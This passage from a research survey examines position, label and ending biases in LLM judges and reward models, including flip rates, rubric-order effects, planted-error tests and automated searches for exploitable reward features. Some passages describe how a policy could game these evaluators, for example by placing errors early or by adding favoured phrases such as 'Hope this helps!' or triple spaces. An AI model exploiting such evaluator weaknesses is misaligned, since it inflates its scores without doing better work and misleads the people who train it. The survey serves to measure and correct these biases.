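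The effect on a whole benchmark can be large. With verdicts labelled X and Y, Villuri and colleagues measured a flip rate of 73% for Qwen3-8B on JudgeBench when they read verdicts from the first token, and 51% when they used generated verdicts for the uncommitted pairs. Accuracy changed by less than one point in seven of their ten tests, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would probably not notice that the position measurement was wrong.

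All 924 pairs come from Qwen3 models with at most 8 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini almost always started with a verdict under the same prompt, leaving too few uncommitted pairs to study. A judge can also open with one letter but choose the other after reasoning, which happened on up to 5.5% of the committed pairs the researchers checked.

Developers can check in advance how often a judge starts its response with a verdict. This takes one pass through the model per prompt and doesn't require knowing the correct answers. In these tests, generating text only for prompts where the judge doesn't start with a verdict would have avoided 85.5% of the generation.

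### Labels and places

In most judge prompts, the first answer is also labeled "Answer A". A judge that picks it every time might be biased toward the first position or toward the letter A, which is common in text and often marks the correct option in exam questions. An ordinary swap test cannot separate these two biases, because whichever answer comes first is still labeled A.

Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, tested whether judges choosing the best of three or four generated images favour the first position or its label. With the images labelled A to D, Qwen3-VL-4B picked the first one in 48.8% of calls, compared with 27.8% by chance. Seo then replaced the letters with arbitrary two-character codes with no natural order. The judge still picked the first image in 51.8% of calls, so it preferred the position rather than the letter A.

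Labels can still affect other judges. In the tests by Villuri and colleagues, Qwen3-8B flipped on 51% of JudgeBench pairs with the labels X and Y, 70% with A and B, and 78% with 1 and 2. A fuller test would vary position and label separately, so that "B" sometimes comes before "A". If the judge keeps choosing the same letter after it moves, the label is the cause.

Seo's larger judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, is a real example of judge Y. It picked the first image in 27.3% of calls, almost exactly the chance rate, but its choice changed with the order on 43% of prompts. Seo used greedy decoding, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain these changes.

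### Predicting a flip from inside the judge

Judging every pair in both orders requires twice as many comparisons. Shaik and colleagues asked whether a judge's internal state during the first comparison could predict which verdicts would flip when the order was swapped. They recorded the hidden state immediately before the verdict and trained a linear probe on it, which computes a weighted sum of the state's values and converts it to a probability.

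The table reports AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen flipping pair than to a randomly chosen stable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The baseline combines the judge's stated confidence, the verdict probabilities, the lengths of the answers and the answer chosen, all of which can be seen without the hidden state.

| Judge | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Baseline | Probe | Probe on MT-Bench |
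|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 50% | 0.578 | 0.640 | 0.685 |
| Qwen3 4B | 31% | 0.668 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3 8B | 37% | 0.776 | 0.850 | 0.853 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 0.508 | 0.621 | 0.734 |

The probes for the last column were trained without any MT-Bench data, so something they learned carries over to different questions and answers.

A probe could do well just by detecting which slot the judge is about to choose. If a judge strongly favours the second slot, its votes for that slot are the most likely to flip. Shaik and colleagues therefore also compared flipping pairs with stable pairs on which the judge had chosen the same slot. The probe's lead over the baseline grew for every judge, to between 0.108 and 0.126.

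Flips also mark pairs on which the judge is unreliable. The first verdict agreed with JudgeBench's answer key on 60% to 69% of stable pairs and 47% to 51% of flipping pairs. A developer could use the probe to decide which pairs need a second look, although Shaik and colleagues did not test how much work this would save. The probe requires the model's hidden states, which companies do not provide for closed models. Even if the probe predicts flips, the judge may not use the same information to reach its verdict.

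### Substitutes for the swap test in scalar reward models

An ordinary scalar reward model cannot change its preference in a swap test, so a useful test has to change something inside the response. There are four main ways to do this.

- Move the same content. The tester reorders sentences or list items and compares the rewards. The parts must be independent of each other, like the three facts about the Moon.
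- Plant an error at different depths. The tester puts the same mistake near the beginning, middle or end and measures how far the reward falls each time. The mistake should be equally serious wherever it appears, so a wrong step that spoils a whole proof is a poor choice.
- Truncate the response. The tester cuts it at several points and watches how the reward changes as text disappears. This mixes the loss of content with the effect of an unnatural ending, and Nikulkov's half-response tests show how unreliable ordinary reward models are on unfinished text.
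- Compare matched pairs. The tester produces two versions of a response that differ in one attribute, such as the opening phrase, and averages the difference in reward over many prompts.

Noise is much less of a problem with scalar reward models because they do not sample their output. The same text gets the same score, apart from tiny computing differences. The difficulty is changing only the position of a sentence, since moving it can also break a pronoun reference or a transition, and that error may itself change the score.

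Reward has no natural unit, so the size of an effect also needs a reference. One option is to convert the difference in reward to a win probability with the Bradley-Terry formula. Another is to compare the difference with the usual reward gap between two responses to the same prompt, which shows whether the effect is large enough to change which response wins.

### Searching for reward-model biases automatically

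Matched pairs test an attribute that someone has already thought of. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) also use LLMs to propose the attributes. They define a bias as an attribute that raises the reward on average but makes a response worse according to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they use as a proxy for human judgment.

The search starts with prompts on one topic, such as Python debugging. Six open models answer them, and the reward model scores the answers. An LLM then reads the scored answers and suggests features more common among the high-scoring ones. Another LLM rewrites answers to add each feature while changing as little else as possible, and the program measures how the reward model and Claude respond.

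The program keeps the features that the reward model favors most and Claude favors least, asks an LLM for variations on them, and repeats this for five rounds. One series of variations began with spelling mistakes, which lowered the reward, followed by repeated words, which lowered it further, then extra spaces, which raised it, and finally triple spaces between words. Triple spaces raised the reward by 0.41, equivalent to a 60% chance of beating the same text with normal spacing. Claude chose the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time.

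Wang and colleagues ran the search on Skywork-V2-8B, which then ranked first on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The search produced 17 candidate biases from seven of 20 topics. In a final test on new prompts, 10 of the 17 had statistically significant effects on both the reward model and Claude. To pass, an effect had to appear with at least two of three rewriting models, which makes it less likely that one rewriter's habits caused the effect.

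The candidates included a fixed opening sentence that promised objective analysis "As an AI" and the fixed ending "Hope this helps!" Comparing matched responses with and without such a phrase measures the combined effect of its wording and position. To isolate the effect of position, a tester would also need versions with the same phrase elsewhere in the response.

The search can miss a preference for a feature that varies little among the sampled responses. In a separate check, Wang and colleagues gave a reward model artificial preferences, including one for responses that start with a word such as "Sure". The LLM often identified the preference even when they added a lot of noise to the scores, but it did best when some responses had the feature and others did not. If nearly all the sampled responses put their conclusion at the end, the first step is unlikely to suggest that the conclusion's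 position matters.

Rewriting also introduces errors. To save money, Wang and colleagues usually compared a rewritten response with the untouched original, so any general improvement made by the rewriter is credited to the attribute. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier remedy, double-rewrite correction, in which both versions are rewritten, so the rewriter's habitual changes largely cancel out.

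RewardExplainer tests each proposed feature in both directions. It adds the feature to the lower-scoring of two responses, which should raise the reward, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower the reward. A rewriter that only polishes the text may pass the first test but tends to fail the second.

Many plausible-sounding explanations fail the double test. For one Llama-based reward model, 46% of the features that GPT-4o proposed worked when added, but only 36% worked in both directions. He et al. then trained a small Qwen3 model on the results of such tests, and its figures rose to 65% and 48%. Even then, about half of its explanations for why one response had scored higher failed when tested by editing the responses.

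## Does order matter when only one response is being scored?

Yes, order still matters. Scoring responses one at a time removes the competing answer from the judge's prompt, but the rubric is still a list, and the user's question may contain another list. Reordering either list can change the score even when the response stays the same.

### The order of the score descriptions

Position bias is harder to see in a rubric than in a pair of answers. If most responses deserve a 4 and the description of a 4 always stands fourth, even an unbiased judge will pick the fourth line most often. Xu and colleagues separated each score from its place by showing the judge the same five descriptions in ten orders:

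| Forward rotations | Reverse rotations |
|---|---|
| 1 2 3 4 5 | 5 4 3 2 1 |
| 2 3 4 5 1 | 4 3 2 1 5 |
| 3 4 5 1 2 | 3 2 1 5 4 |
| 4 5 1 2 3 | 2 1 5 4 3 |
| 5 1 2 3 4 | 1 5 4 3 2 |

Across the ten orders, each score appears in each position exactly twice. A judge that gives a response the same score in all ten orders, whether a 4 or a 2, therefore picks each position twice. Without position bias, each position receives 20% of the choices, however generous or harsh the judge is. A judge that always picked the first score listed would give every response an average score of 3.

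Xu and colleagues tested six open models on 2,816 items from four data sets: the chat benchmarks MT-Bench and Vicuna-Bench, SummEval, and a set of stories called HANNA. The table shows how often each judge chose the first and last descriptions on SummEval and HANNA, which have human ratings on several criteria.

| Judge | First, HANNA | Last, HANNA | First, SummEval | Last, SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
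| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.4% | 18.9% | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.2% | 20.6% | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6% | 21.2% | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17.4% | 24.3% | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.3% | 24.9% | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.9% | 29.3% | 11.5% | 31.4% |

On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B picked the last description 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. The last position would get 20% without bias, so order must have changed at least 11% of this judge's scores. GPT-OSS-120B chose each position about equally often on SummEval. On all four data sets, Gemma-3-27B over-selected the last position and GPT-OSS-20B over-selected the first. Every judge received the same prompts, so the direction of the bias depends on the model.

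To estimate the strength of the preference, Xu and colleagues fitted a model much like the slot-preference model for pairs. The probability that a judge chooses score $\ell$ when its description stands in place $s$ is proportional to

$$e^{\gamma_\ell+\beta_\ell+\alpha_s}.$$

Here $\gamma_\ell$ measures how well the description fits the response, $\beta_\ell$ is the judge's general bias toward that score, and $\alpha_s$ is its bias toward the position. Across the five positions, $\alpha$ had a standard deviation of 0.72 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.15 for GPT-OSS-120B. Moving a description from an average position to one whose $\alpha$ is one standard deviation higher roughly doubles its odds of being chosen with Gemma-3-27B and raises them by about 16% with GPT-OSS-120B.

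Changing the sampling temperature barely affected the bias. Writing the descriptions as continuous prose instead of a list made the bias about 20% stronger on average, so the list layout is not the cause.

The bias also appeared with rubrics of two, three and nine levels, and for five of the six judges it was weakest at three or five. For Gemma-3-27B, the bias increased by about half between five levels and nine on HANNA and SummEval, the only data sets in the nine-level average. On those two, Cramér's V, a measure of uneven choice that does not depend on sample size, works out at about 0.147 for five levels, compared with 0.220 for nine. This judge was less biased on the other data sets, which lowers its overall five-level average to 0.114 and makes the increase look like a near doubling.

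### How many individual scores change

As with pairs, a judge that favours no position overall can still change individual scores when the order changes. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) counted these changes in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* by scoring each response with the usual 1-to-5 rubric and again with each of four altered versions. Two versions reordered the score descriptions, and two kept the order but replaced the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals. The table shows the share of scores that changed on the 2,780 responses of BiGGen Bench, a benchmark with a separate rubric for each question.

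| Judge | 5 down to 1 | Random order | Letter grades | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% |

Most changes were small. When reversing the order changed a score from GPT-4o, the score moved by 1.2 points on average.

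Some of the changes may be noise, because Li and colleagues set the temperature to 0 but did not report repeating the original prompt. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran prompts twice at temperature 0 on the same benchmark. Scores differed between runs on 3% of responses for Gemma-4-31B and 19% for GPT-5 mini. Noise of that size could explain much of the smaller figures in the table, but probably not the 46% for Qwen3-8B.

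Changing the order in which the scores are listed can improve a judge's agreement with human scores. On BiGGen Bench, listing the scores from 5 down to 1 slightly raised all five judges' rank correlation with human scores. On FLASK, another benchmark with human scores, it raised the correlation for three judges and lowered it for two. These results give no reason to think that the conventional order, from 1 to 5, is the most accurate.

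Reordering the options also affects decision models, a newer kind of evaluator that picks from a list without writing anything. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *More Choices, Fewer Decisions*, gave nine such models the same items with the options in two random orders. The two choices matched on only 58% to 78% of items when the options formed a graded scale, but on at least 95.6% when they were unordered categories, such as topics.

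For Jev, one of the nine models, the figure on graded scales was 74%. Noise explains little of that disagreement. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) repeated identical requests asking Jev to choose between two texts, and its choice changed only about 2% to 3% of the time.

Neighbouring levels of a scale are easy to confuse, so the result resembles the finding that judges flip their verdicts most often on close pairs. However, the comparison is confounded because the graded tasks were also much harder, with the models choosing the correct level on less than 30% of the graded items.

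Average accuracy would not have revealed the problem, since shuffling the options changed it by less than one percentage point for every model. Changes from right to wrong roughly cancelled changes from wrong to right, and many other changes were from one wrong level to another, which does not affect accuracy.

### Rankings and agreement with people

Small changes in score matter most when a developer uses the scores to choose among responses. Xu and colleagues ranked four responses to each prompt twice, once by average score over the ten balanced orders and once by average score over ten runs in the usual order. The top response differed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the data set.

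| Judge | Top response changed, MT-Bench | Vicuna-Bench | SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 15.0% | 28.8% | 41.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.2% | 36.2% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28.8% | 16.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.8% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.8% | 30.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5% | 25.0% | 33.2% |

Of the six judges, GPT-OSS-120B had the weakest position bias and Gemma-3-27B the strongest, yet the top response changed more often with GPT-OSS-120B on all three data sets. Order changes the ranking only when it affects one response more than another, which an average preference for the first or last place does not measure.

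Ties are common when a judge scores responses separately, and they probably account for part of these figures. Averaging over ten orders can separate two responses that share the top score, which changes the winner without reversing a preference.

Balancing the order changed the rankings more reliably than it improved agreement with human ratings. Xu and colleagues compared each judge's correlation with human ratings under ten balanced orders and under ten runs in the usual order. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-27B, which most clearly favoured one end of the list, were the only judges to improve significantly on both HANNA and SummEval. GPT-OSS-20B's correlation rose by about 0.08 on each data set, and Gemma-3-27B's rose by 0.07 on HANNA and 0.03 on SummEval. The other four judges improved significantly on one data set each, and no judge got significantly worse.

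Xu and colleagues conclude that balancing helps mainly when the judge is strongly biased. Part of that gain may come from averaging varied scores rather than from removing the bias. At temperature 0, ten runs in one order give nearly the same score, while ten different orders can give a spread of scores whose average falls between whole numbers and so distinguishes responses that would otherwise tie. The study also found that random orders did about as well as balanced ones, and that a few orders were enough for most of the gain.

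### The order of the criteria

For rubrics that ask for several scores at once, Xu and colleagues rotated the criteria in the same way, using 12 orders for HANNA's six criteria and eight for SummEval's four. A criterion's average score depended on its position in the list in 58 of the 60 combinations of judge and criterion.

The gap between a criterion's average scores in its best and worst positions, averaged over criteria, was between 0.21 and 0.53 points on a five-point scale. The largest single gap was 0.80 points, for Qwen3.5-9B on SummEval. On HANNA, the same judge scored a story's engagement 0.52 points above its usual average when that criterion came first and 0.25 points below when it came fourth.

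A judge can be nearly unaffected by the order of the score descriptions and still be affected by the order of the criteria. GPT-OSS-120B chose each position in a list of score descriptions almost equally often, but moving a criterion on HANNA changed that criterion's average score by up to 0.54 points. Balancing the order of the criteria significantly improved agreement with human ratings in six of 12 combinations of judge and data set. The largest gain was for GPT-OSS-20B on HANNA, where the correlation rose from 0.20 to 0.29.

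Asking about each criterion in a separate call removes the list of criteria, and the rubric-judging tool in *Autorubric* (2026) does this by default. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, used separate calls for their main tests to avoid halo effects, in which a judge's opinion about one quality affects its scores for others. Each criterion still has a list of score descriptions, so the *Autorubric* tool also shuffles those.

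### Reversed scales and preferred numbers

When Li and colleagues reversed the list of descriptions, each description kept its number, so "excellent" was still a 5. Kim and colleagues changed the pairing, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor. A judge that follows the descriptions should choose the same description as before and write its new number. Kim and colleagues converted the reversed scores back to the usual scale, measured how often they matched the originals, and compared this with how often two runs of the original prompt matched.

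In 30 of 35 comparisons, covering seven judges on five benchmarks, reversing the scale lowered agreement by more than two percentage points beyond the noise between repeated runs. On SummEval, two runs of GPT-4o mini with the same prompt matched on 90% of scores, but a run with the normal scale and one with the reversed scale matched on only 65%.

Reversing the order lowered Gemma-4-31B's agreement with its own scores by 17 percentage points and GPT-5.4's by four. When nothing changed, Gemma-4-31B matched its earlier scores 98% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 86% of the time. Normal and reversed scores matched 81% of the time for Gemma-4-31B and 82% for GPT-5.4, so the two models look equally reliable if this is the only comparison made.

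Reversing the scale also changed the top-ranked system on BiGGen Bench for two of the seven judges. With GPT-4o mini, the system rankings under the normal and reversed scales had a Kendall correlation of only 0.29. In contrast, when Agrawal and Mamidi tried different rating formats on three decision models, the level of the scores shifted, but the order of the texts often stayed the same.

Kim and colleagues' test mixes the effect of position with the effect of changing what the scores mean. When a rubric still lists the scores from 1 to 5, assigning "excellent" to 1 also moves that description from the end of the list to the start. Agreement could have fallen because of the new position, the unfamiliar meaning of the numbers, or both.

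*Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) gives separate evidence that models prefer certain numbers. When asked to generate random scores, Llama favoured the highest scores, Gemma favoured both ends of the scale, and Qwen and Mistral tended to produce a 1. Adding a description of the judging task to the prompt changed these preferences considerably, so a developer cannot measure them once and reuse the result. The balanced rotation keeps these preferences from being mistaken for position effects, because each number appears equally often in each position.

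### Lists inside the user's question

A scalar reward model usually sees no rubric, but its prompt can still contain a list. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five scalar reward models on questions with four answer options. They moved the correct option to different positions in the question and recorded how often each model still picked it.

In the multiple-choice version, the options were labeled A to D, and the response gave both the letter and the answer, such as "The answer is B. Paris." In the free-form version, the question ended with a sentence like "The answer is either Paris, Rome, Madrid, or Vienna", and the response was just "Paris".

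The table gives results for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The multiple-choice columns show the standard deviation of accuracy across the four places. For example, accuracies of 70%, 70%, 55% and 55% have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The free-form columns show the gap in accuracy between having the correct option first and having it last. An unbiased model would score close to zero in every column.

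| Reward model | Favoured place | Multiple choice, GSM8K | Multiple choice, MMLU | Free-form, GSM8K | Free-form, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Last | 27.7 | 15.0 | 37.2 | 19.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | First | 17.2 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | First | 7.8 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | First | 10.8 | 5.3 | 18.2 | 3.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | First | 7.6 | 0.8 | 24.3 | 1.8 |

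DeBERTa, a reward model from 2023, strongly favoured the last option. The four newer models favoured the first, usually by much less. Their bias was small on MMLU and larger on mathematics, but it varied widely between data sets. Skywork-Llama-8B had a gap of 24.3 points on free-form mathematics and no gap on free-form questions from BigBench, a collection of reasoning tasks.

DeBERTa may have relied on position because it was poor at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. In a separate test on GSM8K, it preferred a correct solution to a wrong one of similar length only 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. Skywork-Llama-8B was right 75% of the time in the same test, so weak ability does not explain its result.

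The free-form version is the cleaner of the two because it has no option letters, so letter effects can't be confused with position effects. The response text is also the same wherever the correct option appears, so any change in reward must come from the change in the question.

Fein and colleagues varied where the correct option appeared in the user's question, which the policy does not write, so their results do not show that a reward model favours content at the beginning or end of a response. A policy could still learn from such rewards to prefer options that users list first, but these tests do not show that it could earn a higher reward by rearranging its own sentences.

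## Do the ending and the conclusion of a response count for more than the rest?

Some evaluators give more weight to the ending or the conclusion. One scalar reward model caught planted errors best near the end of long responses, and many evaluators of mathematics overlook faulty steps when the final answer is right. Evaluators may penalize an error in the last paragraph more because of its position, and they may give a final answer more weight because it is the answer. These effects are easy to confuse because the final answer usually comes at the end.

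### Planting one error at different depths

Huang and colleagues designed their planted-error test to vary the position of an error and little else. They took 100 instructions from Long-form RewardBench and had Gemini 2.5 write eight responses to each, from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens long. They then made two copies of each response, inserting a false statement or a harmful phrase into one and a similar but true or harmless sentence at the same place in the other. The evaluator passes if it prefers the copy with the true or harmless sentence. Because both copies contain an insertion, it cannot pass just by detecting one.

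A response of 1,000 tokens has one insertion point, a response of 2,000 tokens has two, and so on up to eight. That makes 36 insertion points per instruction. With 100 instructions and two kinds of error, the test has 7,200 pairs.

GPT-4o, used as a judge, missed errors in the middle of a response more often than at the beginning or end, and it did worse as responses got longer. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model was much less affected by length, but it caught errors best near the end.

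The test covers only these two models, both from 2024, and leaves out reasoning tasks. Huang and colleagues show accuracy by position only as heat maps, which makes the size of the effects hard to judge. GPT-4o wrote each false statement to fit the surrounding text, so errors may have been easier to spot in some parts of a response than in others. The harmful phrases avoid this problem because they came from a prepared list.

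Newer judges may treat positions more evenly, at least in short texts. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (Aksoy, Sabrio et al., 2026) changed one sentence in Wikipedia passages of up to 19 sentences by inserting "not", swapping "and" and "or", or replacing a name. Seven judges then rated how similar each changed passage was to the original, from 0 to 100. GPT-4o deducted up to 5.3 points more, and Gemma 4 up to 6.0 points more, when the change was in the first half than when it was in the second. For the other five judges, including three GPT-5.6 models, the difference was about one point or less.

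GPT-4o penalised early changes most in short passages, but caught errors well at both ends of long responses. These results don't contradict each other because the tasks are too different. Aksoy and colleagues measured similarity to a reference text, not quality. When they removed the descriptions of the score bands from the prompt, Gemma 4's extra penalty for early negations fell from 6.0 points to 0.9.

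Correct text after an error may also soften the error's effect on the score. In an example from Nikulkov, a reward model trained to give meaningful scores at every token scored a list of Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8. The score dropped sharply at the mistake, then partly recovered over the correct numbers that followed. This is a single example, and ordinary reward models are not trained this way.

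### Cutting away parts of a solution

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed whole parts of mathematical solutions to see which parts a reward model's score depends on. They used three process reward models, which score each step, and one outcome reward model, which scores only the complete solution. All four estimate the probability that a solution is correct.

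Each model chose the best of several solutions after the researchers deleted the question, the first half of the steps or the last half. The table shows how often the chosen solution had the right answer, averaged over four benchmarks. The Skywork models chose from 16 solutions and the Llama models from eight.

| Reward model | No selection | Complete text | No question | No first half | No last half |
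|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork process, 1.5B | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.5% | 64.6% |
| Skywork process, 7B | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 66.4% | 64.5% |
| Llama process, 8B | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 30.8% | 29.7% |
| Llama outcome, 8B | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 32.6% |

With the complete text, the larger Skywork model improved accuracy by 3.0 points over no selection. Deleting the question reduced that gain by 0.2 points, deleting the first half by 1.0, and deleting the last half by 2.9, nearly all of it. The Llama outcome model, by contrast, lost about three points whichever part was missing.

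Differences of a point or less in this table mean little. Without the question, the larger Skywork model's accuracy fell by 2.0 points on one benchmark and rose by 2.6 on another. The rise is probably noise, since removing the question is very unlikely to have helped the model.

The large drops do not prove that the Skywork models give the ending too much weight either. If 16 solutions begin the same way and some go wrong later, their first halves don't show which will fail, so even a perfect evaluator would have to guess. For process models, deleting the end also changed which step supplied the score, because Xu and colleagues used the score at the last step the model was given.

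In a separate test, they measured how much each deletion changed the smaller Skywork model's score. Deleting the question generally changed it least, and deleting every step to leave only the final answer changed it most. If the score depended only on the answer, removing the steps would barely have changed it, so the steps do affect the score. That could be because the score depends on whether the steps are correct, or because a bare answer is unlike the solutions in the model's training data.

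Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is consistent. But the models did use the question when they had one. Pairing solutions with the wrong questions lowered accuracy with the Llama outcome model to 24.0%, slightly below the accuracy without selection.

### The final step in process reward models

The final answer is only one of the steps that a process reward model scores, so it should not dominate the result. Developers usually combine the step scores by multiplying them or taking the lowest, so one very low score can give the whole solution a low score. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that in several such models the final answer often received the lowest score and so dominated the result.

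Four open models gave the final step their lowest score in more than 40% of responses. The share was much lower for two models that the researchers trained themselves. The researchers also tested the models on solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark for locating errors in mathematics, that had a right answer but a faulty step. The last column below pools the results for all 521 of these solutions.

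| Process reward model | Lowest score on the final step | Error located despite a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Over 40% | 14% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Over 40% | 17% |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | Over 40% | 21% |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | Over 40% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Much lower | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Much lower | 66% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the common practice of optimizing these models for best-of-N sampling. The usual best-of-N test checks only whether the chosen solution has the right answer, so a model that gives lower scores to right answers with faulty steps does no better on the test and may do worse. In one of their comparisons, a model trained on automatic labels beat one trained on human labels in best-of-eight, by 65.9% to 64.9%. But it was much worse at locating errors, scoring 40.1 against 56.5 on a measure that combines accuracy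 on faulty and sound solutions.

The automatic labels are also weighted toward the ending. To label a step in a solution, developers have a language model complete the solution from that point several times and count how often it reaches the right answer. This method, called Monte Carlo estimation, measures the chance of eventual success, so a faulty step can get a good label if the model corrects the mistake in its completions.

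Suppose a solution contains a slip that the writer could still correct, but it ends with a wrong answer. Its steps might score 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and finally 0, because the solution can no longer succeed once it gives the wrong answer. The lowest score falls on the final step, which is correct under the labels. Some of the 40% may therefore be correct predictions of failure. The figure shows that the final step often determines the total, but not that these models would give the same error a lower score if it came later.

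### Right answers with flawed reasoning

A more direct test of the conclusion's weight is to attach a right answer to bad reasoning. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built 1,001 such mathematical solutions by deleting a necessary step, shuffling the steps, removing a premise from the question, or having a language model write a circular argument. Nine reasoning models, told to judge the reasoning strictly, then graded the solutions from 0 to 3.

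Claude Fable 5 gave full marks to 16.6% of these flawed solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro to 21.1%, GPT-5 to 48.4% and o1, a model from 2024, to 74.8%. When both the reasoning and the answer were wrong, no model gave full marks to more than 2.6%.

The wrong answers do not explain all of this difference, because the solutions also had different kinds of flaws. Those with wrong answers contained ordinary mistakes, such as bad arithmetic, while the others had missing steps. A missing step is harder to call an error, since a reader may be able to fill it in, and people were close to chance at spotting such gaps.

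Overall, though, right answers misled people much less. In a test on school-level problems, 195 adults recognised 74.5% of the flawed solutions with right answers and 80.3% of those with wrong answers.

The shuffled solutions show that an evaluator can also pay too little attention to order. In one, the calculation of the hours someone watched on Friday came before the figures it depended on. GPT-5.4 solved the problem itself, got the same answer, wrote that the order was not ideal, and gave the solution full marks.

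Sun and colleagues isolated the effect of the answer by taking flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and adding 1 to the final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The models' rejection rates for the altered solutions ranged from 50.5% for Qwen3-4B to 87.3% for Qwen3-235B. The researchers got similar rates when they kept the original text and replaced only the model's hidden states at the answer with those from the altered version.

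This is strong evidence that the conclusion can decide the verdict, but weaker evidence that a wrong answer makes a judge read the steps more carefully. The altered answer no longer follows from the steps, so a judge can reject the solution for that mismatch and still miss the original flaw. Criticism of the flawed steps did appear more often in the models' written reasoning after the researchers replaced the hidden states, but such explanations do not always reflect how a model reached its verdict.

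The final answer also affects how process reward models judge a solution. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, one of the better models in the table above, rejected 93.8% of flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of flawed solutions with right answers.

Judges have the same difficulty with ordinary solutions that have not been deliberately altered. In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had experts label 2,530 solutions to university-level problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the final answer correctly in 89.6% of cases, but the solution as a whole in only 78.9%. With extended reasoning, the figures were 88.2% and 82.3%. The gap was smaller for GPT-5 with extended reasoning, which scored 90.2% and 88.1%.

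These experiments measure how much a correct answer influences the verdict, but not how much its position matters. A tester could separate the two by putting the answer in the first line, before the reasoning, and again adding 1 to it. If the verdict changed just as often, the evaluator would be responding to the answer regardless of its position. If it changed less often, placing the answer at the end would be increasing its influence.

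### Late errors and favoured endings

An evaluator can be good at detecting late errors without giving higher scores to a particular kind of ending. Inserting the same error at different points in a response tests how well the evaluator detects late errors, and comparing its scores for a response with and without a closing line tests whether that ending affects the score.

In the Moon example, a reward model that is sensitive to late errors might deduct more points for "It is larger than the Earth" when that sentence comes last. If adding "Hope this helps!", a candidate bias from Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy's search, raised the reward of every version, true or false, the model would have a preference for that ending.

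The planted-error test cannot detect a preference for certain closing lines, because the two copies in a pair nearly always end in the same way. A policy could exploit sensitivity to late errors by making its errors early, where they lower the reward less, and could raise its reward by ending with a favoured line without changing the rest of the response.

Some endings deserve a higher reward because they give the reader information. Fein and colleagues tested reward models by adding a line that stated low, medium or high confidence to an answer. A model should score the high-confidence line higher when the answer is right and the low-confidence line higher when it is wrong, so a tester has to try the same endings on both right and wrong answers. If the model scores the high-confidence line higher in both cases, it is rewarding the ending regardless of its accuracy.

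### When the conclusion should count for more

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that whether a right answer with flawed steps deserves a high score depends on what the developer wants to reward. The high score is a mistake if the aim is valid reasoning, but it is right if the aim is a correct final answer. Someone who needs only a number may therefore reasonably accept an evaluator that mostly checks the number.

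The final answer can also serve as evidence about the steps, provided that bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer. Estimates of how often it does vary:

- *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that mismatches between answer and reasoning were very rare on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.
- *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) gives low reasoning scores to 66 of 996 solutions with right answers, or 6.6%.
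- Wang and colleagues found that 17.0% of responses to their university-level problems had a right answer and a flawed derivation.

Difficulty probably explains part of the variation. When Zhang and colleagues checked solutions by hand, right answers with faulty steps were more common on harder problems. The method of checking may matter too. The MATH-500 result relies on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Sun and colleagues found that language models often miss flaws behind a right answer. Gemini had reference solutions, which should have helped, but the true rate could still be higher.

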